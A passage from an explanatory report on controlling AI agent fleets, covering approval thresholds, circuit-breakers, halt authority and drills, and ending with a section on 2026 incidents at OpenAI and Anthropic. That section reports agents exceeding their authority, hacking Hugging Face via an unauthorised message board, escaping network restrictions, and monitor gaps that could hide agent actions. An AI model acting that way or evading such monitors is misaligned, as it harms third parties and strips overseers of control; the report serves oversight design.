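A low threshold wastes reviewers' time, and a high one misses risky changes. A simple comparison gives a starting point. A review is worth its cost when the loss it could prevent, multiplied by the chance of preventing it, is greater than the cost of the review. This means that the threshold should be roughly:

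Threshold = cost of a review / chance that the review prevents the loss

If a review takes ten hours at $50 an hour and prevents a failure in 2 percent of cases, the threshold is a failure cost of $500 / 0.02 = $25,000. The 2 percent is a guess. At the British financial firms the FCA studied, 3.8 percent of major changes caused an incident, so assuming a much higher rate than that would be optimistic.

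Waiting for a review can cost more than the review itself. Eighteen agents that save 25 cents a refund save $2,160 a day, over four times the $500 cost of the review. Adding one day's delay to that cost would raise the threshold to $133,000. It is better to review the request while engineers are still preparing the agents, so that the review adds no delay.

This comparison treats one loss of $1 million as equal to 40 losses of $25,000. The retailer can absorb the small ones, but the large one would reach finance's limit for a single failure. As the fleet approaches that limit, the retailer should lower the threshold. If the loss before halt is already $990,000, even an addition of $21,600 needs approval.

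The retailer could also test different thresholds against a year of past changes. Suppose it made 200 changes, of which ten later proved harmful:

| Threshold | Changes reviewed | Cost of reviews | Harmful changes reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 8 | $4,000 | 3 of 10 |
| $25,000 | 40 | $20,000 | 7 of 10 |
| $5,000 | 120 | $60,000 | 9 of 10 |

Lowering the threshold from $100,000 to $25,000 costs $4,000 for each extra harmful change that reviewers see. Each of those changes could lose the retailer at least $25,000 in an hour, so the extra reviews are probably worthwhile. Lowering it again to $5,000 costs $20,000 for each extra harmful change, and none of those could lose more than $25,000 before somebody stopped the agents. Reviewers would also miss some faults, particularly with three times as many requests to read. The retailer should stop at $25,000 and leave smaller changes to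 colleagues and automatic tests.

One harmful change in this example, perhaps a reworded instruction that made agents accept the wrong kind of photograph, stays below even the lowest threshold. No limit based on the size of a change would catch it, so the approval process can't replace monitoring.

### Learning from incidents and near misses

The retailer will set its first threshold with little evidence, so it should plan to revise it. For every incident and near miss, staff should record which change came before it, the size of that change under the formula, and whether anyone reviewed it. A near miss is a fault that something stopped before it did harm. For example, an agent might send 300 refunds to closed accounts and the bank might reject them. The retailer would lose nothing, but the same fault could have sent the money to strangers.

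Often the numbers in the formula need correcting, rather than the threshold. If a drill shows that staff take three hours to stop the agents, the existing fleet's loss before halt is $72,000 instead of $24,000. Another 18 agents would then add $64,800 to that loss, so adding them now needs approval under the same $25,000 limit.

Incidents reveal only the faults that someone noticed. In the example, reviewers never saw 160 of the 200 changes, so the retailer should review a random sample of them afterwards. If it checks 16 and finds one that should have gone to the approvers, the best estimate is that ten of the 160 should have. The true number could be anywhere from one to nearly 50, so the retailer should check more changes before deciding whether to change the threshold.

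A year without incidents is also weak evidence for raising the threshold. If none of the 160 smaller changes caused an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 / 160, or about three incidents a year. The retailer might instead raise the threshold only for one kind of change with a long record, such as adding identical agents on the same model.

After a bad incident, people tend to demand that every change go to the approvers. The retailer should first find out whether a review would have helped. It could mix the request that led to the incident with nine others and give them to reviewers who don't know which one went wrong. If they approve it again, a lower threshold would not have prevented the incident, and the money would be better spent on tests or faster detection.

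The records may also show departments avoiding the gate. Twenty more agents add $24,000, which is below the threshold, and 21 add $25,200, which is above it. If the retailer receives a dozen requests for 19 or 20 agents in a year and none for 21 or 22, managers are probably keeping their requests below the threshold. The cumulative limit restricts how much they can gain by doing this. The pattern may still mean that reviews take too long, so the retailer should ask the managers why they do it before tightening the rule.

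Customer service can propose a new threshold, but finance should set it. A reduction can take effect at once, but an increase should wait until the next full review so that nobody can raise the threshold on the day they need a larger fleet.

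## Circuit-breakers for one agent and for the whole portfolio

Reviewers will approve some harmful changes and never see others, so the retailer also needs circuit-breakers to stop agents that are already at work.

### Running, halted and on trial

The idea reached software from electrical engineering. *Circuit Breaker* (2014) credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising it as a way to protect one program from the failure of another. Suppose the retailer's website asks a courier's system for delivery dates and the courier's system stops answering. Every page then waits for a reply, and the waiting requests use up memory until the website fails too. A circuit-breaker between the two systems prevents this by moving between three states:

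| State | Engineers' name | What happens | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Closed | Requests go through while software counts recent failures | Too many failures within a set period |
| Halted | Open | Every request fails at once, without reaching the courier | A timer runs out |
| Limited trial | Half-open | A few requests go through | Several successes in a row restore normal running; one failure restores the halt |

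The engineers' names come from electrical circuits, where current flows only when the circuit is closed. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* explains that the trial is limited because a recovering service may fail again if all the held-back requests arrive at once.

Agents need a different version. When the courier's system fails, it returns an error or nothing at all, but when an agent refunds the wrong person, the payment system records the refund as successful, so the retailer has to count some other sign of failure. The breaker should also stay open until a person resets it, rather than closing on a timer, because a faulty refund instruction will still be faulty after 15 minutes.

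The trial has to be longer too. If a fault misdirects one refund in 100, ten trial refunds will all be correct about 90 percent of the time. As with the readiness certificate, ruling out an error rate that high with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 refunds with no errors. Ten agents could issue them in an hour and a half, but staff would need ten hours to check them.

### Setting a trigger

Suppose the 200 agents normally send four refunds an hour to the wrong person, which is the most that the certificate's 3,000 clean tests left room for. Suppose too that software can spot these refunds soon after payment, perhaps because the card doesn't belong to the customer who placed the order. The hourly count will vary by chance. If errors occur independently and at a steady average rate *λ*, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* errors in an hour:

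P(*k*) = *λ*ᵏ × e^(−*λ*) / *k*!

With an average of four, the chance of 14 or more is about 1 in 13,100. A year has 8,760 hours, so a rule that halts the agents at 14 errors in a clock hour would cause about 0.7 false halts a year. Other limits give these results:

| Errors in an hour that halt the agents | False halts a year | Average time to catch a rise to 8 an hour | Time to catch a jump to 40 an hour |
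|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71 | 3.5 hours | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 8 | 9 hours | 18 minutes |
| 14 | 0.7 | 29 hours | 21 minutes |
| 17 | 0.01 | 11 days | 26 minutes |

The choice of limit hardly affects how soon the rule catches a large jump, but it greatly affects how soon it catches a small rise. If every refund went wrong, the count would reach 14 in about 13 seconds. Even if the payment system then took a minute to stop, the loss would be about $5,000, compared with $240,000 when people had to notice the fault and answer an alarm before the system halted.

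The last column assumes that the jump starts at the beginning of the hour. If it starts 45 minutes into the hour, the count reaches only about 13 before it resets, and the rule takes 36 minutes to catch the jump. Counting over the latest 60 minutes avoids this delay but creates more chances for a false halt, so a limit of 14 would cause about five false halts a year. Raising the limit to 16 cuts that to about 0.4 a year and catches the jump in about 20 minutes whenever it starts.

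Real errors are less regular than the Poisson model assumes. If errors average six an hour during four busy hours each evening, a limit of 14 would cause about five false halts a year in those hours alone. The retailer should set separate limits for busy periods or count errors per thousand refunds.

Some triggers, such as a spending budget, don't require anyone to know which refunds are wrong. The agents normally pay out $240,000 an hour, so the payment system could stop them if they reach $280,000 in any hour. If fraudsters pushed every refund to the $100 limit, that budget would run out after 42 minutes. Darapaneni and colleagues group budgets and breakers together as one control function. Computing budgets are useful too. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) cites a two-week laboratory test in which agents got stuck in loops that lasted nine days.

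### Catching a slow drift

A rise from four errors an hour to eight takes 29 hours to catch because the rule forgets everything at the end of each hour. A cumulative-sum test carries the excess forward. Each hour, software adds the new errors to a running total and subtracts six, which is halfway between the normal rate and the rate worth catching. The total never goes below zero:

New total = max(0, old total + errors this hour − 6)

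The agents halt when the total reaches 11. In this example the error rate has just doubled:

| Hour | Errors | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 9 | 13: halt |

No single hour came near 14. On average, this test catches a rise to eight in about six hours and causes one false halt every two years. The retailer should also keep the simple limit, because a total updated hourly can miss a sudden jump for most of an hour.

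Both tests fail if nobody can yet tell which refunds are wrong. Marín and Chaudhary propose comparing an agent's recent behaviour with its usual pattern, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each type of action, software takes the recent share *q* and the usual share *p*, then adds up:

*D* = Σ *q* × ln(*q* / *p*)

If the agents usually pay 70 percent of claims, refuse 20 percent and refer 10 percent to staff, but now pay 85 percent, refuse 10 percent and refer 5 percent, *D* is about 0.06. Over 100 claims, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 450 times, and 200 agents handle 100 claims in about a minute. But a batch of broken kettles could also change the mix of decisions, so this signal is a better reason to alert staff or restrict the agents than to halt them. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet tested their system in practice.

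Microsoft suggests that machine learning could adjust a breaker's thresholds to recent traffic. This is risky for agents because the software will treat a fault as normal if the fault grows slowly enough.

The retailer should let only a few triggers halt agents and use the rest to alert people. Fifty triggers, each causing 0.7 false halts a year, would stop the agents about 33 times a year, or once every 11 days. Staff would soon learn to reset the breaker without investigating. Raising all 50 limits to 17 would cut the total to one false halt every two years, but each trigger would then take 11 days to detect a doubling.

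### When all the agents fail together

Suppose each of the 200 agents fails on 1 percent of days. The average is two failures a day, but the average doesn't show whether the agents fail separately or together:

| | Agents fail independently | All failures have one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average agents failing each day | 2 | 2 |
| Days with at least one failure | 87% | 1% |
| Days when 20 or more fail | One in about 90 billion years | Three or four a year |
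| Days when all 200 fail | Never, in practice | Three or four a year |

Most fleets are somewhere between the two. If only a tenth of each agent's failures come from a shared cause, all 200 still fail together about once every three years. A report that gives only the average failure rate would look the same in every case.

Breakers on individual agents can miss a shared fault. If errors across a fleet of 200 agents jump from four to 40 an hour, each agent averages one error every five hours, and more than 80 percent make none in any given hour. No single agent looks broken, but a breaker that counts errors across the whole fleet reaches its limit in about 20 minutes.

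A fleet-wide error limit is too crude for a single faulty agent. If one agent misdirects all 20 refunds it issues each hour, the fleet's error count takes 35 minutes to reach the limit of 14, and the breaker then stops the 199 healthy agents too. A limit of three errors an hour for each agent would stop the faulty one in nine minutes. It would also stop about two healthy agents a year by mistake, which customers would hardly notice.

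The retailer needs a third count that combines errors across departments. Suppose refunds, deliveries and customer accounts each have agents on the same model, with four errors an hour in each department. If an update doubled the rate in all three, each department's own limit would take 29 hours on average to catch it. A combined count with a limit of 28 would take about four hours, with a similar number of false halts. Software can use the registry to find which agents share a model, tool or credential, and keep a combined count for each group.

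### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The American stockbroker Knight Capital had no breaker of this kind on 1 August 2012, when its order-routing software went wrong. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the failure. A technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending orders to the market even after the customers' orders had been filled.

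Knight's software turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had mistakenly sold $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the software ran.

Knight had information that could have prevented or limited this. Before trading opened, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't display the limits or generate alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. One trading group had automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies,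 but the firm as a whole had none.

The SEC's market access rule already required more than this. Brokers must have controls that block orders once a customer or the whole firm exceeds a preset financial threshold, as well as erroneous or duplicate orders. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight settled the charges for $12 million without admitting or denying most of the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's compliance staff had concluded in 2011 that the firm met the rule, after an assessment that mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The retailer could make the same mistake if it confirms that its breakers work but doesn't look for failures that none of them would catch.

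The Knight Capital case is good evidence for connecting limits to the system that sends the money. But it is only one case, and Knight's software traded much faster than refund agents issue payments.

### How much to stop

Once a trigger goes off, the retailer has to choose how many agents to halt:

| Halt by | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | One agent has a corrupted memory or strange behaviour | A shared fault continues in the others |
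| Model | Errors began after a model update | Purchased software may use the same model without saying so |
| Tool | Only refunds are going wrong | Agents may reach the same result another way, such as with gift vouchers |
| Credential | Somebody has stolen a key | Agents that use employees' logins continue |
| Business unit | One department wrote a bad instruction | Other departments may have copied it |
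| Everything | Harm is growing and nobody knows the cause | Useful agents stop, including those that prevent fraud |

A breaker should cover things that fail together. Microsoft warns against using a single breaker for several independent providers. If the retailer pays refunds through two banks and only one has a fault, a shared breaker might block both. It might also block neither, if the healthy bank's results hide the errors. When nobody knows the cause, it is safer to halt broadly and then restart the groups that investigators clear.

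A full stop can cost more than the fault. At $3 in phone calls and lost goodwill for each delayed refund, stopping 200 agents for an hour costs about $12,000. That is cheap if every refund is going astray, but 40 wrong refunds an hour cost only $2,400. Fourteen errors might still be the start of something much larger, so the retailer could pause for long enough to look. It could also use graded limits:

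| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Running total reaches 11 | Lower the refund limit to $50 and check a larger sample |
| 14 errors in an hour | Let agents prepare refunds, but hold the payments for up to 30 minutes |
| 40 errors in an hour, or no cause found during the hold | Stop all refund agents |

Markets offer a little evidence on this choice. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated traders reacting to erroneous orders under either a price limit or a complete trading halt. With the same settings, the two were about equally good at preventing price falls, though the limit did worse in some versions of the simulation. This is weak support for graded limits, because the study covered only mistaken orders in individual stocks and a refund fleet has no market price.

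Marín and Chaudhary's design lets software tighten limits or stop an agent, but never loosen them. Otherwise an attacker could behave well until the software loosened the limits, then attack. The limits will only get tighter until a person resets them, so someone has to review them regularly.

### Half-finished refunds and money already paid

If each refund takes an agent three minutes, a halt catches about 200 of them partway through. The retailer needs a rule for each stage:

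| Stage at the halt | What to do |
|---|---|
| The agent has the claim but hasn't decided | Keep it in a queue and tell the customer to expect a delay |
| The agent has approved the refund but not sent it | Hold it and check it again once the cause is known |
| The payment is on its way | Ask the bank to cancel it if the details look wrong |
| The customer has the money | Add it to a list for investigation |

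Each refund should carry a reference number that the payment system accepts only once. Otherwise an agent that restarts after sending a payment but before recording it might pay the customer again. Microsoft describes saving requests during a halt and replaying them afterwards, which works for a courier's delivery dates. But the retailer shouldn't replay a faulty agent's decisions, so the corrected agents should start those claims again.

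Stopping the agents doesn't recover money they have already paid out. Investigators can use the audit trail to list every refund made between the start of the fault and the halt, but they shouldn't reverse them all. If 1 percent of 4,000 refunds were wrong, a mass reversal would take money from 3,960 customers who were entitled to it. The retailer should check the likely errors first, and have staff rather than the same agents ask for the money back.

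Engineers should halt the agents before trying to repair them. Knight's staff looked for the problem while the software kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running the old code as well. Engineers should also save the agents' memory and settings before changing anything. IDC's *When AI Escapes the Sandbox* (2026) lists questions that firms now have to answer, including how to suspend an agent and how to preserve evidence of its behaviour.

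Even after a successful restart, the backlog takes time to clear. An eight-hour halt leaves 32,000 refunds waiting. If the agents can work 10 percent faster than new claims arrive, clearing the queue takes 80 hours. Customer service may ask to raise the speed limit to catch up, but that would be another expansion, at the time when people trust the agents least.

### Who may halt the agents and who may restart them

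It should be easy to halt the agents and harder to restart them, because an unnecessary halt costs the retailer about $12,000 an hour and a mistaken restart could cost $240,000. The authority might look like this:

| Scope | Who may halt | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The automatic rule, or any engineer or reviewer | The agent's owner, after an engineer finds the cause |
| All refund agents | The automatic rule, the payments engineer on call or the finance team | The finance director, after hearing from somebody outside customer service |
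| Every agent | The automatic rule for shared failures, the engineer on call or the head of security | The chief operating officer, one group of agents at a time |

The engineer on call must be able to halt the agents without a manager's permission. Nobody should be punished for halting them in good faith, or people will wait until they are certain something is wrong. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

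A halt must also work when the agents ignore it. A message telling refund-017 to stop works only if the agent reads it, understands it and complies. An agent stuck in a loop may never read it, and an attacker may have told a compromised agent to disregard it. The payment system should instead reject the agents' credentials without waiting for their tokens to expire, and the platform should stop launching new copies.

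The breaker should run on separate machines from the agents, with its own credentials. Agents must not be able to change its limits or its counts. It also should not use the agents' model to decide whether refunds look wrong, since it could then make the same mistakes.

The breaker can also fail silently, so the retailer could require it to send the payment system an "all clear" signal every 30 seconds. The payment system would halt refunds when the signals stop.

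### Do people rush before a halt?

American stock exchanges have the longest record with portfolio-wide halts. All trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent below. Neither of these halts applies from 3:25 p.m. onward. Trading ends for the day if the index falls 20 percent. The 7 percent rule halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

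The exchanges and several trading firms reviewed those days in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities each time, and prices were less erratic afterwards. But the Chicago futures exchange relied on a phone call to learn of each halt and stopped trading about a minute late. In that time, traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. The retailer should connect every related system to the breaker, because its delivery agents could keep sending replacement goods while someone made a phone call.

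The main worry about such halts is that people who expect to be unable to sell will sell early and so bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that predicts it. Investors dislike holding shares they can't sell, so as a halt becomes more likely, prices have to fall further to attract buyers. The paper also examines trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and finds that as the market came closer to a halt, prices became more volatile, trading increased and further falls became more likely.

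China's experience supports the same conclusion. In January 2016 the country introduced a market-wide breaker with a 5 percent threshold, which stopped trading on two of its first four days before the authorities abolished it (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price discovery (the process by which trading settles on a fair price) and increased volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found, in a small group of stocks, that the pull of a stock's own price ceiling grew sixfold on one measure as the index came within 3 percent of a market-wide halt. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) also found signs of this magnet effect in traders' orders.

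Findings differ on whether circuit-breakers have a magnet effect, in which prices fall faster as they near the threshold for a halt. The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of one at 7 or 13 percent, partly because the index kept falling after each halt but never reached 13 percent. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), a trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March halts. Investment Executive reports that the WFE also found a wider gap between buying and selling prices afterwards. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices appeared to fall faster as they approached the threshold, though the New York Stock Exchange reported that they then settled near it on three of the four days.

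Chen and colleagues have the stronger evidence. The Working Group's argument is about where prices went after the halts, not how quickly people sold beforehand. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second, so there was little time to observe trading as the market approached a halt. The exchanges were also judging halts that they run themselves. Even so, a magnet effect doesn't prove that halts do more harm than good, and Chen told Vereckey that designing the best rule would need much more work.

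Regardless of who is right, the retailer's limit of 14 would go out of date as its fleet grew, just as the American thresholds did as share prices rose. The exchanges first set those thresholds in points on the Dow Jones index. By October 1997 share prices had risen so far that a 350-point fall, which triggered the first halt, was a drop of only 4.5 percent, and the exchanges switched to percentages the next year. If the retailer had 400 agents with the same error rate, eight errors an hour would be normal, and the breaker would stop the fleet by mistake about every 29 hours.

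Most of the comparison with market-wide halts fails, however. Refund agents have no assets to sell before a halt, but the people around them may still react to the limit. A fraudster who learned it could steal just below it, and a manager who saw the count at 12 might label the next few errors as correct, so the retailer should hide the running count from both the agents and the department that uses them. A market halt also gives buyers time to look for information and return, but time doesn't repair an agent. And a fall in share prices may be justified, while a refund to a stranger is an error. Knight's failure is a closer match, because one firm's software was doing things that nobody wanted.

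### When nobody can take over

A halt transfers the agents' work to people, if any are available. If the retailer has ten people available and each refund takes two minutes, they can handle 300 of the 4,000 refunds an hour, so an eight-hour halt leaves 29,600 customers waiting. Most can wait for a refund, but a customer who wants to know whether a recalled heater is safe to use tonight needs an answer before then.

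The retailer should decide in advance which work people must continue and keep enough staff for it. For the rest, it could replace the agent with something simpler, such as a conventional program that pays claims below $30 to the original card if the customer hasn't claimed in the past year, and queues everything else. A backup that uses the same model isn't much protection, because it would probably fail with the agents. A different supplier's model is better, but it would still follow any faulty instruction copied from the old setup.

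Human backup also weakens when nobody uses it. Employees who once issued refunds move to other jobs, their logins expire, and the company stops paying for the old software. Each expansion leaves fewer people to take over more work. The approvers should ask for a fallback plan that includes how many cases staff can handle an hour, and refuse any expansion that would leave no safe way to stop the agents doing urgent work. For example, a benefits office that wanted agents to handle all its emergency payments should keep enough trained staff to make those payments by hand.

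### Practising the halt

Stock exchanges and their data systems rehearse market-wide halts four times a year. The MWCB Working Group wanted the most important trading firms to join at least one rehearsal a year and confirm that they could receive the halt message, process the restart and send orders normally afterwards. While preparing for a 2019 rehearsal, the exchanges found that they had different plans for reopening the morning after a full-day halt. They agreed on a common procedure and tested it in September 2020.

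The drills for the readiness certificate test only the stop command, so the retailer should also practise the fallback and the restart. A useful drill would stop part of the fleet without warning at a quiet hour, switch urgent cases to staff, and then restart the agents through the limited trial. Some drills should happen while the usual engineer is away, and at least one a year should involve every agent in the company.

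Drills can themselves cause failures. In October 2011, less than ten months before its larger loss, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test. One of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added a check of the test data to its checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send orders by mistake.

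## How OpenAI and Anthropic halted and restarted agent work in 2026

Drills can show that a stop command works, but they don't test the harder decision of when to restart agents after real misbehavior. OpenAI and Anthropic faced that decision four times in 2026, after agents they were training, testing or using exceeded their authority. Most of the evidence about these cases comes from the two companies, which also decided when the work could resume.

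### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company. The model kept trying at points where earlier models had given up, and it sometimes overstepped its limits in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes the changes that followed:

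- Engineers turned the failures they had seen into new tests.
- They trained the model to remember its instructions better, because it tended to lose track of them during long tasks.
- They built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, rather than one action at a time, and can pause a session and alert the user.
- They made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks between the restart and the July post.

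The replay was a sensible test but provides only weak evidence. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed. Even if the safeguards missed nothing serious in 30 situations, the true rate of serious misses could still be about 10 percent, by the same calculation as for the readiness certificate. OpenAI also acknowledges that it couldn't reconstruct the situations perfectly and that the model might not try the same thing twice. If the model behaved well in a replay, that replay didn't test whether the monitor would catch misbehavior.

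OpenAI replayed failures it already knew about, which had probably shaped the new safeguards. If the retailer rebuilt its fraud checks around ten known frauds and then replayed those ten, it would learn little about whether the checks would catch a new one. It should withhold three or four past incidents from the engineers until they finish the checks, then replay those.

When the new monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the model may continue. This is quick, but it lets the person waiting for the result reset the circuit-breaker. Since the restart, OpenAI has been adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often, which it aims to do without weakening the safeguards. But a more lenient monitor lets agents do more, so OpenAI should repeat the replay after each adjustment.

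### Stopping and reopening research after the Hugging Face hack

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload, such as a training run or an evaluation, to decide which could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes. OpenAI gave priority to safety research.

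OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. On 18 August, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI tested the safeguards on smaller runs. Many workloads for Astra, a forthcoming model, also remained on hold. OpenAI had decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities.

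This resembles the retailer's plan to restart agents one cleared group at a time, and it also depends on a complete list of what was running.

OpenAI also set time limits for its monitoring. Detectors watch the model's internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

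By November, OpenAI had added a central control that stops research workloads from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. If the retailer applied all these limits to 200 agents, a fault that made every refund wrong could cost this much:

| Stage | Longest time | Refunds sent | Value at $60 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert reaches staff | 30 minutes | 2,000 | $120,000 |
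| Staff try to rule out a real problem | 30 minutes | 2,000 | $120,000 |
| The stop takes effect | 35 seconds | 39 | About $2,300 |

Halving the time staff have to decide would save up to $60,000, while an instant stop would save only $2,300. The first 30 minutes start when the monitor detects the problem, so each hour the fault goes undetected before then adds $240,000.

This rule's strongest feature is that staff who are unsure must pause the work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's own account it depends on people. OpenAI later removed the human step for one trigger. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

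Before the hack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The August rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model, and every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use, though this varies widely between workloads. If the retailer's agents cost two cents a refund to run, a similar monitor would add $384 a day at 200 agents, a small part of the $24,000 they save.

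### What outsiders could establish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the hack and reported in August. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces its account. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They focused on 7 to 13 July and tried to form their own understanding of the agents' behaviour. The agents had coordinated the hack on an unauthorised message board. Nolan reports that Redwood concluded the agents were seeking a better score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme.

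If agents misbehave because training rewards high scores, they may do so again in another environment, so closing one escape route isn't enough to make a restart safe. OpenAI's decision to review each workload and change its rewards fits that explanation.

In six days, the investigators could help establish what the agents had done, but not whether the new monitoring would stop the next failure. OpenAI also controlled their access and could redact their report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

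In a separate review, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to assess its monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports. If the retailer had the same gap, between 5,760 and 24,000 refunds a day would never trigger an alert.

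OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary about ten weeks after the exercise ended. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, unlike in some earlier evaluations.

Past agent activity needs review even when current work is well monitored. OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity since the Hugging Face incident and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of these agents probably finished before anyone could halt them, as in the Medicare case, which OpenAI recorded only weeks later.

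### Anthropic's pause

At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments. The training pause lasted several weeks, according to Nolan. It followed two incidents reported in late July, one during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model had continued to treat its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

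Mills and Sabin (2026) point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. Either the guardrails had not been enough or people had not followed them, and in both cases the company needed a way to stop.

Anthropic has since built a tool that scans a model's actions during a task. If an action looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, the tool blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's August rule gives people up to 30 minutes to investigate before the task is stopped. Stopping at once makes sense in a test environment, where a false alarm usually means losing only one run. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, moved about 150 product engineers to security work from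 April, and engaged METR to review the incidents.

The AI Security Institute paused its own highest-risk cyber evaluations. In its August incident report, it committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute made these changes and was able to resume most evaluation work in the week of 1 October. The institute judged its own progress, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but outsiders could compare the restart with the commitments published in August.

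### OpenAI stops tool-using work

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training got past network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other tool-using work on its most capable models. This pause was broader than the two-week one in August, which had covered reinforcement learning on models intended for release. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

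During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research systems. They found previously unknown weaknesses, including ways to escape isolated environments, and OpenAI fixed them. It reported that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors".

This claim does not rule out a model finding a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors can see, so safety depends on the monitors working and on a quick response. The test also used OpenAI's existing models, while the purpose of restarting was to train more capable ones. OpenAI has therefore reserved computing power to attack its own systems continuously, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

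The models resumed training without live internet access, using a stored copy of part of the web. OpenAI had introduced this arrangement before 20 September, and the model had found a way out of it. The restart therefore relied on the repairs and stronger containment rather than a new restriction. OpenAI plans to keep models offline during training until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI hasn't explained what those improvements would be.

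OpenAI described the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, 22 days after the models resumed training. Outsiders could question the evidence only after the company had acted on it.

### Safety cases before training

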